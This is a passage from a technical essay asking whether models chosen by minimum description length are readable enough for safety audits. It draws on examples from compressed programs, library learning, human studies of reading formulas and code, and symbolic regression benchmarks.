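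### What a shortest program looks like

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) gives reasons to expect the shortest model to be unreadable. One is that a maximally compressed object looks like noise. Suppose p is the shortest program that outputs some data, and a much shorter program q outputs p. Then "run q, and run whatever it outputs" would produce the data with fewer bits than p, which is impossible. So p contains no pattern that could make it much shorter. Readable text is full of such patterns, including repeated names, consistent layout and comments that restate the code.

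Looking like noise as a string of bits does not rule out being readable after decoding. The best code for the drain law θ√h is also a patternless string, but it decodes to four familiar symbols. What matters is what the decoded model looks like, and here is a shorter version of the tank program:

```
def f(l,p,u,s):s|=l>80>=p and random()<1e-4;return max(0,l+u-l**.5/2-4*(s<(l>80))),s
```

The shortened program has 84 characters, a third of the original, and makes the same predictions. Measuring length in symbols instead of characters would remove the reason for the one-letter names, and software can restore the layout. But the expression for the relief valve would still be hard to read. It is now `4*(s<(l>80))`, which works because Python treats "false" as less than "true". Drawn as a tree, this expression has seven nodes, while the readable version, `4 if level > 80 and not stuck else 0`,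 has nine, so the obscure version is shorter by this measure too. Ruthenis expects this kind of mess and thinks that practical adjustments could reduce it. Those adjustments would favour some programs that are not the shortest.

An easy way to shorten a large program is to zip it and add one line that unpacks and runs it. A search for the shortest Python file would find tricks like this. A reviewer could unpack the program, but the search doesn't require the unpacked version to be readable either.

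Another of Wyeth's reasons is Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. So no short program can be a good general predictor of complicated environments. The algorithm that trains a large language model is fairly simple, but the trained model, which is what people use, is not. Ruthenis replies that complex things can still be well organised. People can look things up in Wikipedia even though nobody could memorise it. Game engines and epidemic simulators are also too large for one person to know in full but readable in parts. In all of these cases, however, people arranged the material for others to use.

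### One large program

Does compression itself produce such an arrangement? Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and K(x|y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. Suppose a designer wants a model made of concepts. A concept has a prototype P, such as a typical tank, and instances I₁, I₂ and so on, such as particular tanks with all their readings. The model states the prototype once, and for each instance it states only what the prototype leaves out. Then, up to small terms,

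K(P I₁ I₂ …) ≤ K(P) + Σ K(Iᵢ|P)

The left side is the length of the shortest single program that outputs everything, and the right side is the length of the model made of separate pieces. Adding markers to show where each piece ends turns the pieces into a single program, so the shortest program can be longer than the pieces by at most the length of the markers. It can be much shorter, because it can use anything the instances have in common beyond the prototype.

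If a search can choose any concepts to minimise the right side, it can choose a single concept whose prototype and only instance are both the entire world. This solution has the required format but no useful parts. Copying the prototype takes almost no extra code, so the total is about K(entire world), and no set of concepts can do better.

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the information that the instances share beyond what the prototype contains. For the 300 tanks, a model with a concept for tanks but none for the water main wastes 2,990 bits a minute. If the model adds a concept for the pressure, the tanks share no further information and the difference almost vanishes. The natural abstractions agenda describes this situation, so the inequality does not refute Ruthenis. It does mean that compression gives modular models no advantage, even at best. When the world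 divides neatly, a modular model and a tangled one are about equally short, and small terms such as the markers make the tangled one slightly shorter.

A model of the tanks could be equally short without a variable for the pressure. If the first tank's level reveals the pressure, the model could store that tank's readings instead and use them to predict the other 299 tanks. A reviewer would read that tank 1 determines all the others, and might conclude that draining tank 1 would lower them. The model would predict ordinary operation perfectly but mispredict the effect of draining tank 1.

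### A computer inside the simulator

Developers could try to prevent this by fixing the meaning of the model's parts in advance. For example, they could write a simulator of quantum chemistry, which moves atoms according to known physics. The search would be allowed to choose only the starting arrangement of the atoms and a rule for reading predicted observations off the simulation. Because they wrote the simulator, the developers would know what its state is supposed to mean, and they could pause it and look for a valve or a diamond.

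Using the simulator as intended takes a very long description, because a realistic starting state has to place every molecule, and a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ of them. But the simulator could instead hold a computer made of simulated atoms. The computer would also have many atoms, but most of them could sit in regular patterns, which take little space to describe. If the computer ran the tank program and the reading rule took predictions from its output, the description would be far shorter. A developer who paused the simulation would then find a computer instead of a tank. The predictions might also be better, because any practical chemistry simulator makes approximations.

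Nobody could carry out this search, but less extreme versions are easy to find. "Long Short-Term Memory" (1997) reports that, early in training, the network tended to misuse memory cells as constant offsets. Or suppose developers fix the form of the tank program and let a search decide only when the variable "stuck" was true. While the level is above 80, somebody leaves a hose running that adds 4 cm a minute. Within this form, the shortest explanation is that the valve stuck. A reviewer who trusts the variable's name would send someone to repair a working valve.

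### Restricting the language

A restriction works reliably when the language cannot express the misuse at all. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, so it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears, and training cannot change that. A formula language without loops or memory cannot contain a general-purpose computer. A language that forbids comparing truth values by size would rule out the golfed expression for the valve.

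These restrictions also exclude useful models. A formula without memory cannot represent a valve that stays stuck, and a language without loops cannot express "repeat until the level is below 80". As the language gains the features needed to model a complicated environment, it also becomes possible to write an interpreter in it.

A proposal for "modular induction" adds an explicit hierarchy to get around this. Its simplest version describes stationary patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that follow simple rules. Whenever a pattern repeats, the description replaces it with a pointer to a stored prototype, and prototypes may point to smaller prototypes. This should pick out parts that enthusiasts have already named, such as the six-cell "beehive", but only where the cells match exactly. Since no two oak trees match atom for atom, the method could not find the concept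 of an oak tree.

A more flexible version replaces each prototype with a function Γ that generates instances from a string of bits. Typical instances need short strings and unusual ones need longer strings. The functions come in a fixed order, from Γ₀ to Γ_N, and each may call the ones before it. The search minimises

Σ K(Γᵢ | Γ₀, …, Γᵢ₋₁) + ℓ(world)

where ℓ(world) is the length of the string from which the top function generates the world. In addition, every term in the sum must stay below a limit θ. The limit stands in for working memory, since no function may be more complicated than θ for a reader who knows the earlier ones.

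The limit rules out one enormous function, but one of the functions could still be an interpreter, with the rest of the model written as a single long program that the interpreter receives as its string. Every function would be within the limit, and the long program could be as tangled as before. Setting θ below the length of an interpreter doesn't prevent this, because several small functions can together form an interpreter. Combinatory logic, for example, can express any computation with two operations, each defined in one short line.

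Limiting the strings as well would close this gap. But some things are complicated without having simpler parts, and a model with limited strings could not describe them exactly. Giving up exactness is reasonable, since few plans need atomic precision. The designers would then need a rule for which details to drop, and lossless compression does not provide one.

Designers can also build modules into the model's format. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) represents an environment as a weighted product of many small programs. The researchers chose this format, so the model would be divided into small programs even if a single program were shorter.

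### Libraries of reusable functions

Library learning is the closest working example of compression that produces parts. A library-learning system starts with a small programming language and a collection of programs, and looks for helper functions that the programs could share. As *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) explains, the helpers then act as basic building blocks for later programs. DreamCoder, an influential system of this kind, alternates between solving tasks and compressing its solutions into a library. Stitch is a faster tool for the compression step. The quantity to minimise is a two-part code:

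size of the library + total size of the programs rewritten with it

In *LILO* (2023), several text-editing programs contained the expression `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`, which matches any vowel. Stitch turned this nine-symbol expression into a helper. Two uses take 12 symbols with the helper and 18 without it, counting one symbol for the helper's name and one for each use. Here compression produced a concept that people already have, because "vowel" is useful in many rules about words.

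By the same arithmetic, compression will not create a function that is used only once, because such a function always lengthens the description. A helper with a single use takes 11 symbols, compared with nine for writing the expression in place. Programmers often write single-use functions anyway, to name a step or keep it separate. In a plant with 300 drains and one emergency shut-off, compression would make a function for the drains and leave the shut-off, which a safety reviewer would probably look for first, scattered through the rest of the code.

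Compression also merges things that always occur together. If every tank has both a drain and a relief valve, one function for the total outflow is shorter than two functions that every tank has to call. A person would keep them separate, knowing that an engineer might replace the valves next year. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* tests a related hypothesis, that people choose helper functions they expect to shorten future programs. Existing systems choose ones that compress the programs they have already seen. If the hypothesis is right, a log of past events is not enough to determine which parts people find natural.

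Some direct evidence favours compression. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) showed people pairs of alternative rewrites, each with three programs and a shared library, and asked which was better. Of the objectives compared, description length agreed best with their choices, and token count also did reasonably well. The instructions told people to care most about whether the helper functions were reusable, and warned them that short main programs were not automatically better. The result suggests that compression finds functions that people consider reusable, as the arithmetic would lead us to expect. It doesn't show whether they could predict what the programs would do or find errors in them.

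### What names add

When Stitch extracted the vowel expression, the new function had no name. *LILO* adds a step called AutoDoc, in which a language model reads each new function and writes a name and short description. The model named this one vowel_regex. Later functions could build on it, such as one that defines a consonant as (not vowel_regex) and another that replaces consonants. *LILO* reports that the documentation made the libraries easier to interpret and helped the language model write later programs.

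Compression would never add meaningful names, because a name changes no prediction. A name shows the reader what a part of the model corresponds to in the world, which the data may not determine. A partial remedy is to use a language model to set the code lengths, so that code resembling human-written code gets short codewords. A familiar name such as "drain" might then take fewer bits than a meaningless one, much as the prior learned from physics textbooks shortened familiar combinations of operators. The preference for readable code would then come from the human writing used to train the language model.

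Names can also be wrong, and compression cannot detect that either. A function that tests for "not a vowel" also accepts digits, spaces and punctuation. If the example texts contain only letters, the name "consonant" fits all of them, but a reader who relies on it will make a wrong prediction the first time a text contains a digit.

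## Do shorter models help people predict behaviour and find errors?

Researchers have measured how well people read isolated formulas, apartment-price models and Java methods of different sizes. None of the participants audited a learned environment model, but some of the tasks resemble parts of an audit.

### Remembering formulas and calculating with them

Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed 25 formulas to 20 people who had graduate degrees or were studying for them. The formulas had between 2 and 19 symbols, counting operators, variables and numbers. Participants saw each formula on a screen for ten seconds, then wrote it down from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult).

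Short formulas were much easier. Those with up to seven symbols had median ratings of 0.3 or less, and at least 16 of the 20 people reproduced each one correctly. No formula with 16 or more symbols had more than two correct copies. Length alone accounted for 79% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the formula's shape improved the match, and the best fit was

difficulty = 0.215 + 0.090 × size + 0.085 × depth − 0.257 × blocks − 0.101 × average block size

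Depth is the number of levels in the formula's tree, and a block is a compact group such as u·y. So longer and more deeply nested formulas were harder, but a few compact blocks made them easier. The calculated difficulty is 0.17 for the tank's drain law, 0.5√h, and 0.61 with the false ripple added, if a sine counts like any other operator.

The structure term of the description length, k ln n, does not account for nesting. The table compares this term with the ratings for six of the formulas, counting squaring as one symbol, as the study did.

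| Formula | Symbols | k ln n (nats) | Median difficulty | Correct copies (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (t + u + x)·(y − z) | 9 | 18.7 | 0.375 | 13 |
| t / (((t² − t)·u) − u) | 10 | 17.9 | 0.625 | 10 |
| log x + log y − log t − log x | 11 | 19.7 | 0.375 | 12 |
| ((t·x)/u) − ((y − z)/x) | 11 | 22.9 | 0.625 | 2 |
| ((log t·√u) + (t + x) − y²) / (t·z) | 16 | 39.8 | 0.85 | 0 |
| t·x + u·y + z·y + x·u + t·z | 19 | 37.0 | 0.637 | 2 |

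In some ways k ln n reflects how hard people find a formula better than a plain count of symbols does. The sum of five products has more symbols than the formula above it, but it mostly repeats the same few, so its structure term is smaller, and people found it easier. However, k ln n understates the difficulty of nesting. The formula with t² has the smallest structure term in the table, yet people rated it as hard as formulas with much larger ones.

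A reviewer auditing a model would have the formula on paper and wouldn't need to remember it, so the ten-second limit probably exaggerates the effect of length.

The survey for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* came closer to an audit. It collected 334 responses from university departments, Reddit and Twitter, each with answers to eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. In four questions, respondents predicted a formula's output. In the other four, they judged its behaviour over a range, such as whether it stays bounded and defined while x goes from −1 to 1. The range questions resemble checking a safety property, because the answer has to hold for every value in the range.

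The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence to get a readability score, and fitted a formula to it:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × functions − 4.5 × nestings

"Functions" here are operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and a nesting is one function applied directly to another. The type of symbol affects the score more than the number of symbols. Adding one more number to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, while adding a sine lowers it by 4.1 points, or 8.6 if the sine goes directly inside another function.

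A formula with a shorter description can be harder to read. One of the formulas that description length selected for the very early universe, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), has only six symbols and a structure term of 6.6 nats. The drain law with the ripple has 11 symbols and a structure term of 19.7 nats, yet the readability formula gives it about 67 points and the nested exponentials about 53. The survey included no exponentials, so this comparison assumes that they are about as hard as sines and roots. The readability formula accounted for only about half the variance in the scores. It also pools the two kinds of question, so it can't show whether length matters more for predicting an output or for checking a range.

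The researchers then replaced formula size with their measure in a symbolic regression program, and ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 datasets. Each run produced a list of formulas, from the most accurate to the simplest. Near the accurate end of the lists, the new measure gave significantly lower test error on nine datasets. Its formulas were often longer, in a few cases about twice as long, but had fewer nested sines, exponentials and logarithms. The researchers thought these formulas were at least as easy to read, but did not test this with new readers.

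### Comparing a formula with the right answer

In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) showed 23 volunteers the true equations for 24 physics problems, each beside a formula that a symbolic regression program had found. The volunteers, who had doctorates or were studying for them in fields from mathematics to medical nutrition, rated each formula from 1 (completely different from the true equation) to 5 (equivalent).

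Formulas closer in structure got higher ratings. The ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with edit distance, which measures how many changes would turn one formula's tree into the other's, scaled for size. Their correlation with R², a standard measure of how well a formula fits the data, was 0.005. This difference may be partly because the researchers picked problems where the best-fitting formula and the structurally closest one were different, and showed only formulas that did best on one of the two measures.

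This resembles finding errors when a reviewer already has the correct equations, for example from a plant's design documents. Such a check can catch mistakes that an accuracy test misses. In another part of the study, Matsubara and colleagues added irrelevant variables to their datasets. About 45% of the almost perfectly accurate formulas that one program found contained at least one of these variables. An engineer would recognise the error if a formula for how a tank drains included the tank's colour. The ratings don't measure how well people judge a formula when they have no correct version beside it.

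### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 members of the public in total, to test how well people can predict a model's output and notice its mistakes. In the first experiment, the small model with visible coefficients was the easiest to predict, but seeing the coefficients made people less likely to correct a large mistake. The effect on correcting mistakes did not appear in every experiment.

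The main test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how odd the combination was, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, participants who could see the model's coefficients were worse at correcting this mistake. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake.

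The fourth experiment tested the researchers' suspicion that a display full of numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Some participants saw a warning that the apartment's combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the coefficients once again did worse than those who didn't, but the difference disappeared when the warning was shown.

The number of features had little effect on whether people corrected large mistakes, although it strongly affected how well they could predict a visible model's output. The visible eight-feature model gave the worst results for ordinary apartments, which suggests that showing people all of a large model can be worse than showing them none of it.

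These participants judged one price at a time, while an auditor searches the model for cases where it will fail. The researchers did that when they designed the experiment. They saw from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms, and invented an apartment to exploit this. They note that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. This is only one example, from people who had built the model, but it suggests that a short visible model is more useful to someone looking for failures than to someone using its predictions.

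The third experiment also suggests a precaution for audits. Reviewers could write down what they expect the tank to do at various levels before they read the formula, so that the formula does not influence their expectations.

### Reading programs

The evidence that short programs are easier to understand is weaker. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested 121 measures that might predict whether a person will understand a piece of code, including the number of lines and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. In the study, 63 developers each read up to eight Java methods and said whether they understood them. For each method they said they understood, they answered three questions to check that they did. None of the measures correlated significantly with what the developers said or with how well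 they answered.

The developers also overestimated their understanding. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) reanalysed 440 of these readings in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*. The developers said they had understood the code in 304 of them. They answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of those 304, about a quarter, and got at most one right in 89. Some of the questions may have been hard, but the methods averaged only 38 lines. In an audit, reviewers' statements that they understand the model would therefore be weak evidence that they do. It would be better to ask them what the model does in particular cases and check their answers by running it.

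Short code can be hard to understand when it relies on code elsewhere. In an example from Scalabrino and colleagues, four lines with clear names fetch a cookie for a web address and attach it to a request. The reader can't tell from these lines whether the function that fetches the cookie might fail or return nothing. A library of helper functions also shortens each program by moving code elsewhere, so a reviewer has to count the helpers as part of the reading.

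Later analyses were less negative. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, report that Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found a small but significant correlation when they combined several measures. Muñoz Barón and colleagues also pooled ten experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations, to test a measure called Cognitive Complexity. It adds a point for each loop, condition or sequence of logical operators, and more when one loop or condition sits inside another. People took longer to read code with higher scores and rated it as harder, but the results for whether they answered correctly were mixed.

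Even Cognitive Complexity would favour the less readable version of the tank program. By its rules, the readable version scores 4, for two conditions and two sequences of "and". The 84-character version scores only 1, because it replaces the conditions with arithmetic on true and false values. The number of characters would also favour the 84-character version.

The effect of complexity may also depend on the task. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and Whalley of a first-year programming exam. Complexity measures correlated with how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English. Working out the output is the first audit task, but explaining the purpose is closer to what a reviewer needs to judge whether a rule belongs in the model.

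Two other approaches may suit audits better than a fixed score. De Silva and colleagues trained computer models to predict which of two pieces of code people would find clearer on average. These beat simple guessing in 97% of the set-ups they tried, while models that scored one piece of code at a time often failed to. Someone choosing between several equally accurate environment models needs only such a comparison. Hao, Durães and Hijazi (2025), in *NRevisit*, measure understanding separately for each reader, using an eye tracker to count how often a programmer goes back to each region of the code. They compared the counts with brain recordings of mental effort from 35 programmers, and suggest using the method for AI-generated code. In an audit, it could show which parts of a model a reviewer had struggled with.

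### Is a sparse formula an interpretable one?

Researchers who discover equations from data often call a formula interpretable because it is sparse, meaning it has few terms. Rowan and Doostan (2025) reviewed 16 papers in this field in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*. By their reading, all 16 treated sparsity as at least part of interpretability, and only two also considered whether the terms had a known physical meaning. Rowan and Doostan argue that a formula explains something only when its terms connect to known mechanisms.

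One of their examples is a beam that bends by an amount u under a force F:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer could interpret this formula and find its error mainly because they already know how beams behave. They would recognise the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as the stiffening of a beam that has already bent a long way. They would also notice that the formula predicts less bending under more force once F exceeds λ₁/2λ₂, so it must fail there. If F were instead the number of hours a student spends preparing for a test, and u the result relative to the average, the formula would be just as short, but its terms would have no obvious meaning, and it would be unclear whether the decline at high F was an error.

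A long formula can also have a clear meaning. Rowan and Doostan discuss an equation for an elastic material that contains a logarithm of several exponentials raised to fractional powers. Nobody could tell at a glance how it behaves, but specialists know it gives the energy stored in the material when it deforms. By contrast, Kepler's three laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but nobody could explain why they held until Newton derived them from gravity about 70 years later. Rowan and Doostan therefore define a learned model as interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured part of a model that does. They accept that newly discovered basic principles are uninterpretable under this definition.

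This definition was meant for science and only partly fits audits. Rowan and Doostan say that safety, trust and debugging matter when people apply a discovery, not when they look for one. They would still call the energy equation interpretable if an ordinary neural network computed it, although nobody could then predict its output by hand. The proof that the tank never overflows, by contrast, requires a formula simple enough to reason about, but it would work equally well if nobody knew why the formula contained a square root.

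Mechanisms matter more for the other two tasks, finding errors and judging whether the model matches the world. Torricelli's law follows from the conservation of energy, which gives a reason to trust the square root at water levels outside the logged range. There is no such reason to trust a polynomial that fits the same log equally well. A reviewer who knows the mechanism would also question a ripple in the drain law, because the physics of a plain tank would not produce one.

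The usual reply is that brevity is still a useful proxy, and Rowan and Doostan partly agree. A short formula is more likely to match something a scientist can later derive, as happened with Kepler's laws. An auditor can also reasonably ask an expert to justify every term in a formula with four terms, but not in one with 400. The experiments on formulas and apartment prices also support using brevity as a proxy, at least for predicting a model's output.

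However, the formulas in those experiments were not selected for being as short as possible. Icke and Rosenberg wrote theirs to cover a range of sizes, and the survey generated its formulas at random. Among such formulas, the shorter ones tend to be easier. A search that minimises description length picks out unusual formulas, including any that are short only because they nest functions, and the correlation may be much weaker among those. Penalising nesting directly or using a prior learned from textbook equations can reduce the problem, but neither would show that people can read much larger models. The longest formula in the memory test had 19 symbols, and the Java methods averaged 38 lines, whereas a model of a plant with 300 tanks would have 1,800 lines if each tank needed its own six-line program.

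## How accurate are discovered equations compared with neural networks?

In the memory test, hardly anyone could reproduce a formula with 16 or more symbols. Very short formulas would probably be the easiest to audit, so it matters how much less accurate they are. Work on symbolic regression can help answer this because researchers usually report a formula's size along with its accuracy.

### The frontier of accuracy and size

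Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, which imitates natural selection. As Desmond describes it, the program starts with a population of mostly random formulas, discards those that fit the data badly, and makes new ones from the rest. It can mutate a formula by changing one part, such as replacing a logarithm with a square root, or cross two formulas by swapping branches of their expression trees. Many programs also tune each formula's constants numerically. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) compared 25 methods and found that most of the top performers tune constants this way.

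The search produces formulas of many lengths. A formula belongs to the Pareto front if every formula that fits better is also longer. The table shows the front that a search might return for the 100 drain readings from the water tank. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average.

| Formula | Nodes | R² |
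|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0 |
| θh | 3 | 0.63 |
| θ√h | 4 | 0.991 |
| θ₁√h + θ₂ sin(θ₃h) | 11 | 0.992 |

The straight line θ₁ + θ₂h has five nodes and an R² of 0.95. It is missing from the front because the square root is both shorter and more accurate.

Somebody then has to pick one formula. Desmond lists several common ways to do it: choosing by eye, fixing the size in advance, or looking for the size at which errors on fresh data start to grow. None has a rigorous justification, and the choice can completely change the result. Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment*, use a fixed exchange rate. When they need a single formula, they take the one with the highest value of

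R² − γ × (number of nodes)

With γ = 0.01, the square root scores 0.951 and the formula with the false ripple scores 0.882. With γ = 0, the formula with the ripple scores higher. Otte and colleagues try 0, 0.01 and 0.1 on each dataset and keep the value that works best in cross-validation, which tests formulas on data held back from the fitting.

A fixed γ doesn't adjust for the amount of data. Suppose the drain really had a ripple 0.1 cm high. Including it in the equation would raise R² by only 0.004 and add seven nodes, so γ = 0.01 would reject it even after a million readings, while description length would accept it after just 100.

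### Comparisons with standard regressors

SRBench, a public benchmark first released in 2021, compared 14 symbolic regression methods with standard machine-learning regressors on more than 200 datasets. *GenSR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on 57 SRBench datasets with no known underlying formula. Its method uses a neural network, trained on about 5 million artificial examples, to arrange formulas on a kind of map, then searches the map for one that fits the data. The table shows some of the results, with size measured in tokens (operators, variables and numbers).

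| Method | Mean R² on test data | Mean size |
|---|---|---|
| GenSR | 0.84 | 35 |
| Operon (genetic programming) | 0.79 | 66 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.75 | 20,186 |
| GP-GOMEA (genetic programming) | 0.74 | 30 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 1,517,178 |
| MDLformer (search guided by description length) | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.52 | 3,882 |
| Linear regression | 0.44 | 17 |

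On these datasets, a formula of 35 tokens predicted much better than a neural network about 100 times its size. But the network is a weak baseline. It did worse than the random forest, which suggests it suits this kind of data poorly, and some of the datasets have only a few dozen rows. The comparison also leaves out networks pretrained on many artificial tables, such as TabPFN. According to Otte and colleagues, such networks now match or surpass the classical methods for predicting from tables.

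The choice of datasets may also favour formulas. Aldeia and colleagues note that about half of the original benchmark's problems classed as having no known formula were variations on one family, the Friedman datasets. These were generated from a formula with added noise, so there was a formula for symbolic regression to find.

MDLformer searches for short descriptions, which seems to work best when a short law exists. On 14 noise-free artificial problems that do have exact laws, it reached an R² of 0.990 with an average of 14 tokens, while GenSR reached 0.992 with 21. On the 57 datasets, MDLformer fell well behind.

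### SRBench 2.0

Aldeia and colleagues built SRBench 2.0 to be harder and more varied than the earlier benchmark. They ran 25 symbolic regression methods 30 times on each of 24 datasets, with up to six hours for tuning and one hour for the final search. Twelve of the datasets have no known formula. To choose these, they removed any on which linear regression, or every method in the earlier benchmark, had scored above 0.99, then grouped the rest by size and difficulty and took one from each group. Friedman datasets make up at most a quarter of the selection.

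No method was best on every dataset, and some that did poorly overall came first on a particular dataset. Aldeia (2025) reports in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* that most methods returned formulas with fewer than 50 nodes, but the most accurate ones were usually long. EQL, a small neural network that uses mathematical operators as its units and can be pruned into a formula, had the best average rank for accuracy but came 20th for size. PS-Tree, which divides the data into regions and fits a formula in each, came second for accuracy and 24th for size. Only Rils-Rols was in the top ten for both.

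In October 2026, Otte and colleagues reported better results with RASR, a neural network with 94 million parameters that reads a table of data and writes formulas for it. They first trained it on about 62 million artificial datasets, each paired with a formula. They then used reinforcement learning to reward formulas that fitted data not used to tune their constants, and to penalise long ones. For each new dataset, RASR proposes 1,024 candidate formulas and a conventional optimiser refines their constants. The result is an ordinary formula that people can read without knowing anything about the network.

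RASR had the best average rank for accuracy on the 12 datasets, and its formulas averaged 27 nodes. EQL's formulas had about five times as many and PS-Tree's about 100 times as many. The differences in accuracy were small. On a summary score that is roughly the average R², RASR got 0.68, Rils-Rols got 0.66, and four other methods got 0.65. When each method was scored by its best runs, RASR got 0.75 and six others got 0.74.

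Otte and colleagues also trained versions with stronger penalties on size, which produced shorter but less accurate formulas. They measured how much lower a method's error would have been if it had matched the best method on every dataset. On the eight datasets small enough for RASR to use in full, this gap was about 4% for the standard version, 12% for a version that averaged 19 nodes, and 19% for one that averaged 11. The 11-node version's error was therefore roughly a fifth higher than the standard version's. Judging by the memory test, some people can still take in a whole formula of about 11 nodes at a glance.

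SRBench 2.0 includes no ordinary neural network or tree ensemble among its 25 methods, so it shows how well formulas perform on difficult tabular datasets but not how far they are from the best black-box model.

### Accurate formulas with the wrong law

The other 12 datasets in SRBench 2.0 have only 6 to 236 rows each, and most come with an accepted scientific law. For each one, Aldeia and colleagues picked the discovered formula that came closest to the accepted one in accuracy and size. Four of these formulas are below. The benchmark rescaled the variables, so the constants have no physical meaning.

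| Data | Accepted law | Discovered formula | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsating stars | Brightness depends linearly on log P | −0.94 log P | 0.97 |
| Gas pressure | nRT/V | 0.69 log n + 0.75 + 0.48 e^−V | 0.99 |
| Gravity | Gm₁m₂/r² | 0.34 m₁/(0.83 m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Planets' orbital periods | Proportional to a^1.5 | 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 |

The first is the only law that any method recovered. The formula for gas pressure leaves out the temperature T, and the one for gravity the distance r. Temperature presumably varied too little in the gas data to matter much. But a model of a pressurised tank that used this formula would predict no rise in pressure when a fire heated the tank. Testing on similar data would not reveal this error, but an engineer who read the formula would probably notice it at once.

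The flaw in the planetary formula is harder to spot by reading it. The formula fits the six planets that Kepler knew almost perfectly. But tanh levels off, so after the rescaling is undone, the formula can never predict an orbital period above roughly 40 years. Astronomers later discovered Uranus and Neptune, which take 84 and 165 years to orbit the Sun.

This formula is also a neural network. Many networks apply tanh in each unit, and a network with one input and one such unit computes w₂ tanh(w₁a + b₁) + b₂. So writing a model as a formula doesn't by itself make it behave correctly outside the data it was fitted to.

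On seven of the 12 datasets, at least one method found a formula with at most 29 nodes and an R² that rounds to 1.00. Aldeia attributes this partly to fitting noise. The accepted laws mostly need fewer than 20 nodes, so a more accurate formula was often both wrong and longer than the accepted law.

### Outside the range of the data

These scores are weak evidence of how accurate a model would be in unfamiliar situations. SRBench 2.0 tests on a random quarter of each dataset's rows, so the test rows mostly come from the same range as the training rows.

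Suppose the tank's log contained only levels up to 40 cm. If a search found θ√h, that formula would correctly predict a fall of 4.47 cm at a level of 80 cm. A network with tanh units eventually levels off, and if it did so at the edge of its data, it would predict about 3.2 cm. A network with rectified linear units, another common kind, eventually continues in a straight line, and if it kept the slope it had learned at 40 cm, it would predict 4.7 cm. The formula does better because it is the right law, but a wrong formula can do much worse than either network.

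Exhaustive searches in astrophysics try every formula up to a certain size and rank them by description length. For the 1,590 exploding stars, Desmond reports that 36 formulas had shorter descriptions than the standard cosmological one. The best, θ₀x^x, had a description 4.91 nats shorter than the standard formula's, which makes it 136 times as probable under the prior that the code implies.

The two formulas are nearly the same for nearby stars. If matter makes up a third of the universe's energy today, the standard formula is proportional to (2 + x³)/3. Writing x as 1 + z, where z is the redshift, gives

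(2 + x³)/3 = 1 + z + z² + z³/3

x^x = 1 + z + z² + z³/2 + …

The standard formula and x^x differ by 2.5% at z = 0.5. At z = 9, far beyond the supernova data, the standard formula gives 334 and x^x gives 10 billion. As with the smaller cosmology dataset described earlier, the ranking is only weak evidence against the standard formula.

A second example concerns galaxies, where stars accelerate more than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. A theory called MOND accounts for this without dark matter by changing the laws of gravity or motion at very low accelerations. The exhaustive search found many formulas that described the measurements more briefly than the usual MOND formulas. Most of them did not behave as MOND requires at very low accelerations, but neither did the best formulas the search found in artificial data generated from a MOND formula. The mismatch is therefore not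 good evidence against MOND, because the measurements cover too narrow a range, with too much uncertainty, to determine what happens beyond it.

Three well-known theoretical formulas for the very early universe ranked 1,272nd, 8,697th and 10,839th. The ranking is based on only three measured numbers, so it is almost no evidence for or against the theories.

The formula with the shortest description may be only one of many that fit the data about equally well, so reviewers auditing a model could ask for the others and check where the predictions differ. If two formulas agree on every level in the tank's log but make different predictions above 80 cm, the developers know to measure there next.

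### When noise hides the law

Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, tested how noise affects recovery when the truth is known. They simulated measurements of 150 galaxy clusters whose dark matter followed a standard formula for density at a distance r from the centre:

θ₀ / (r(θ₁ + r)²)

They then searched through 36,217 formulas. With errors of 1% or 5% of the signal, the true formula had the shortest description. With errors of 20%, 40% and 60%, the top-ranked formula was θ₀ / (r²(r + 1)), which has one fewer parameter. The true formula stayed in the top ten at every noise level. Current surveys have errors of roughly 40% to 60%, a level at which the simpler formula ranked above the true one.

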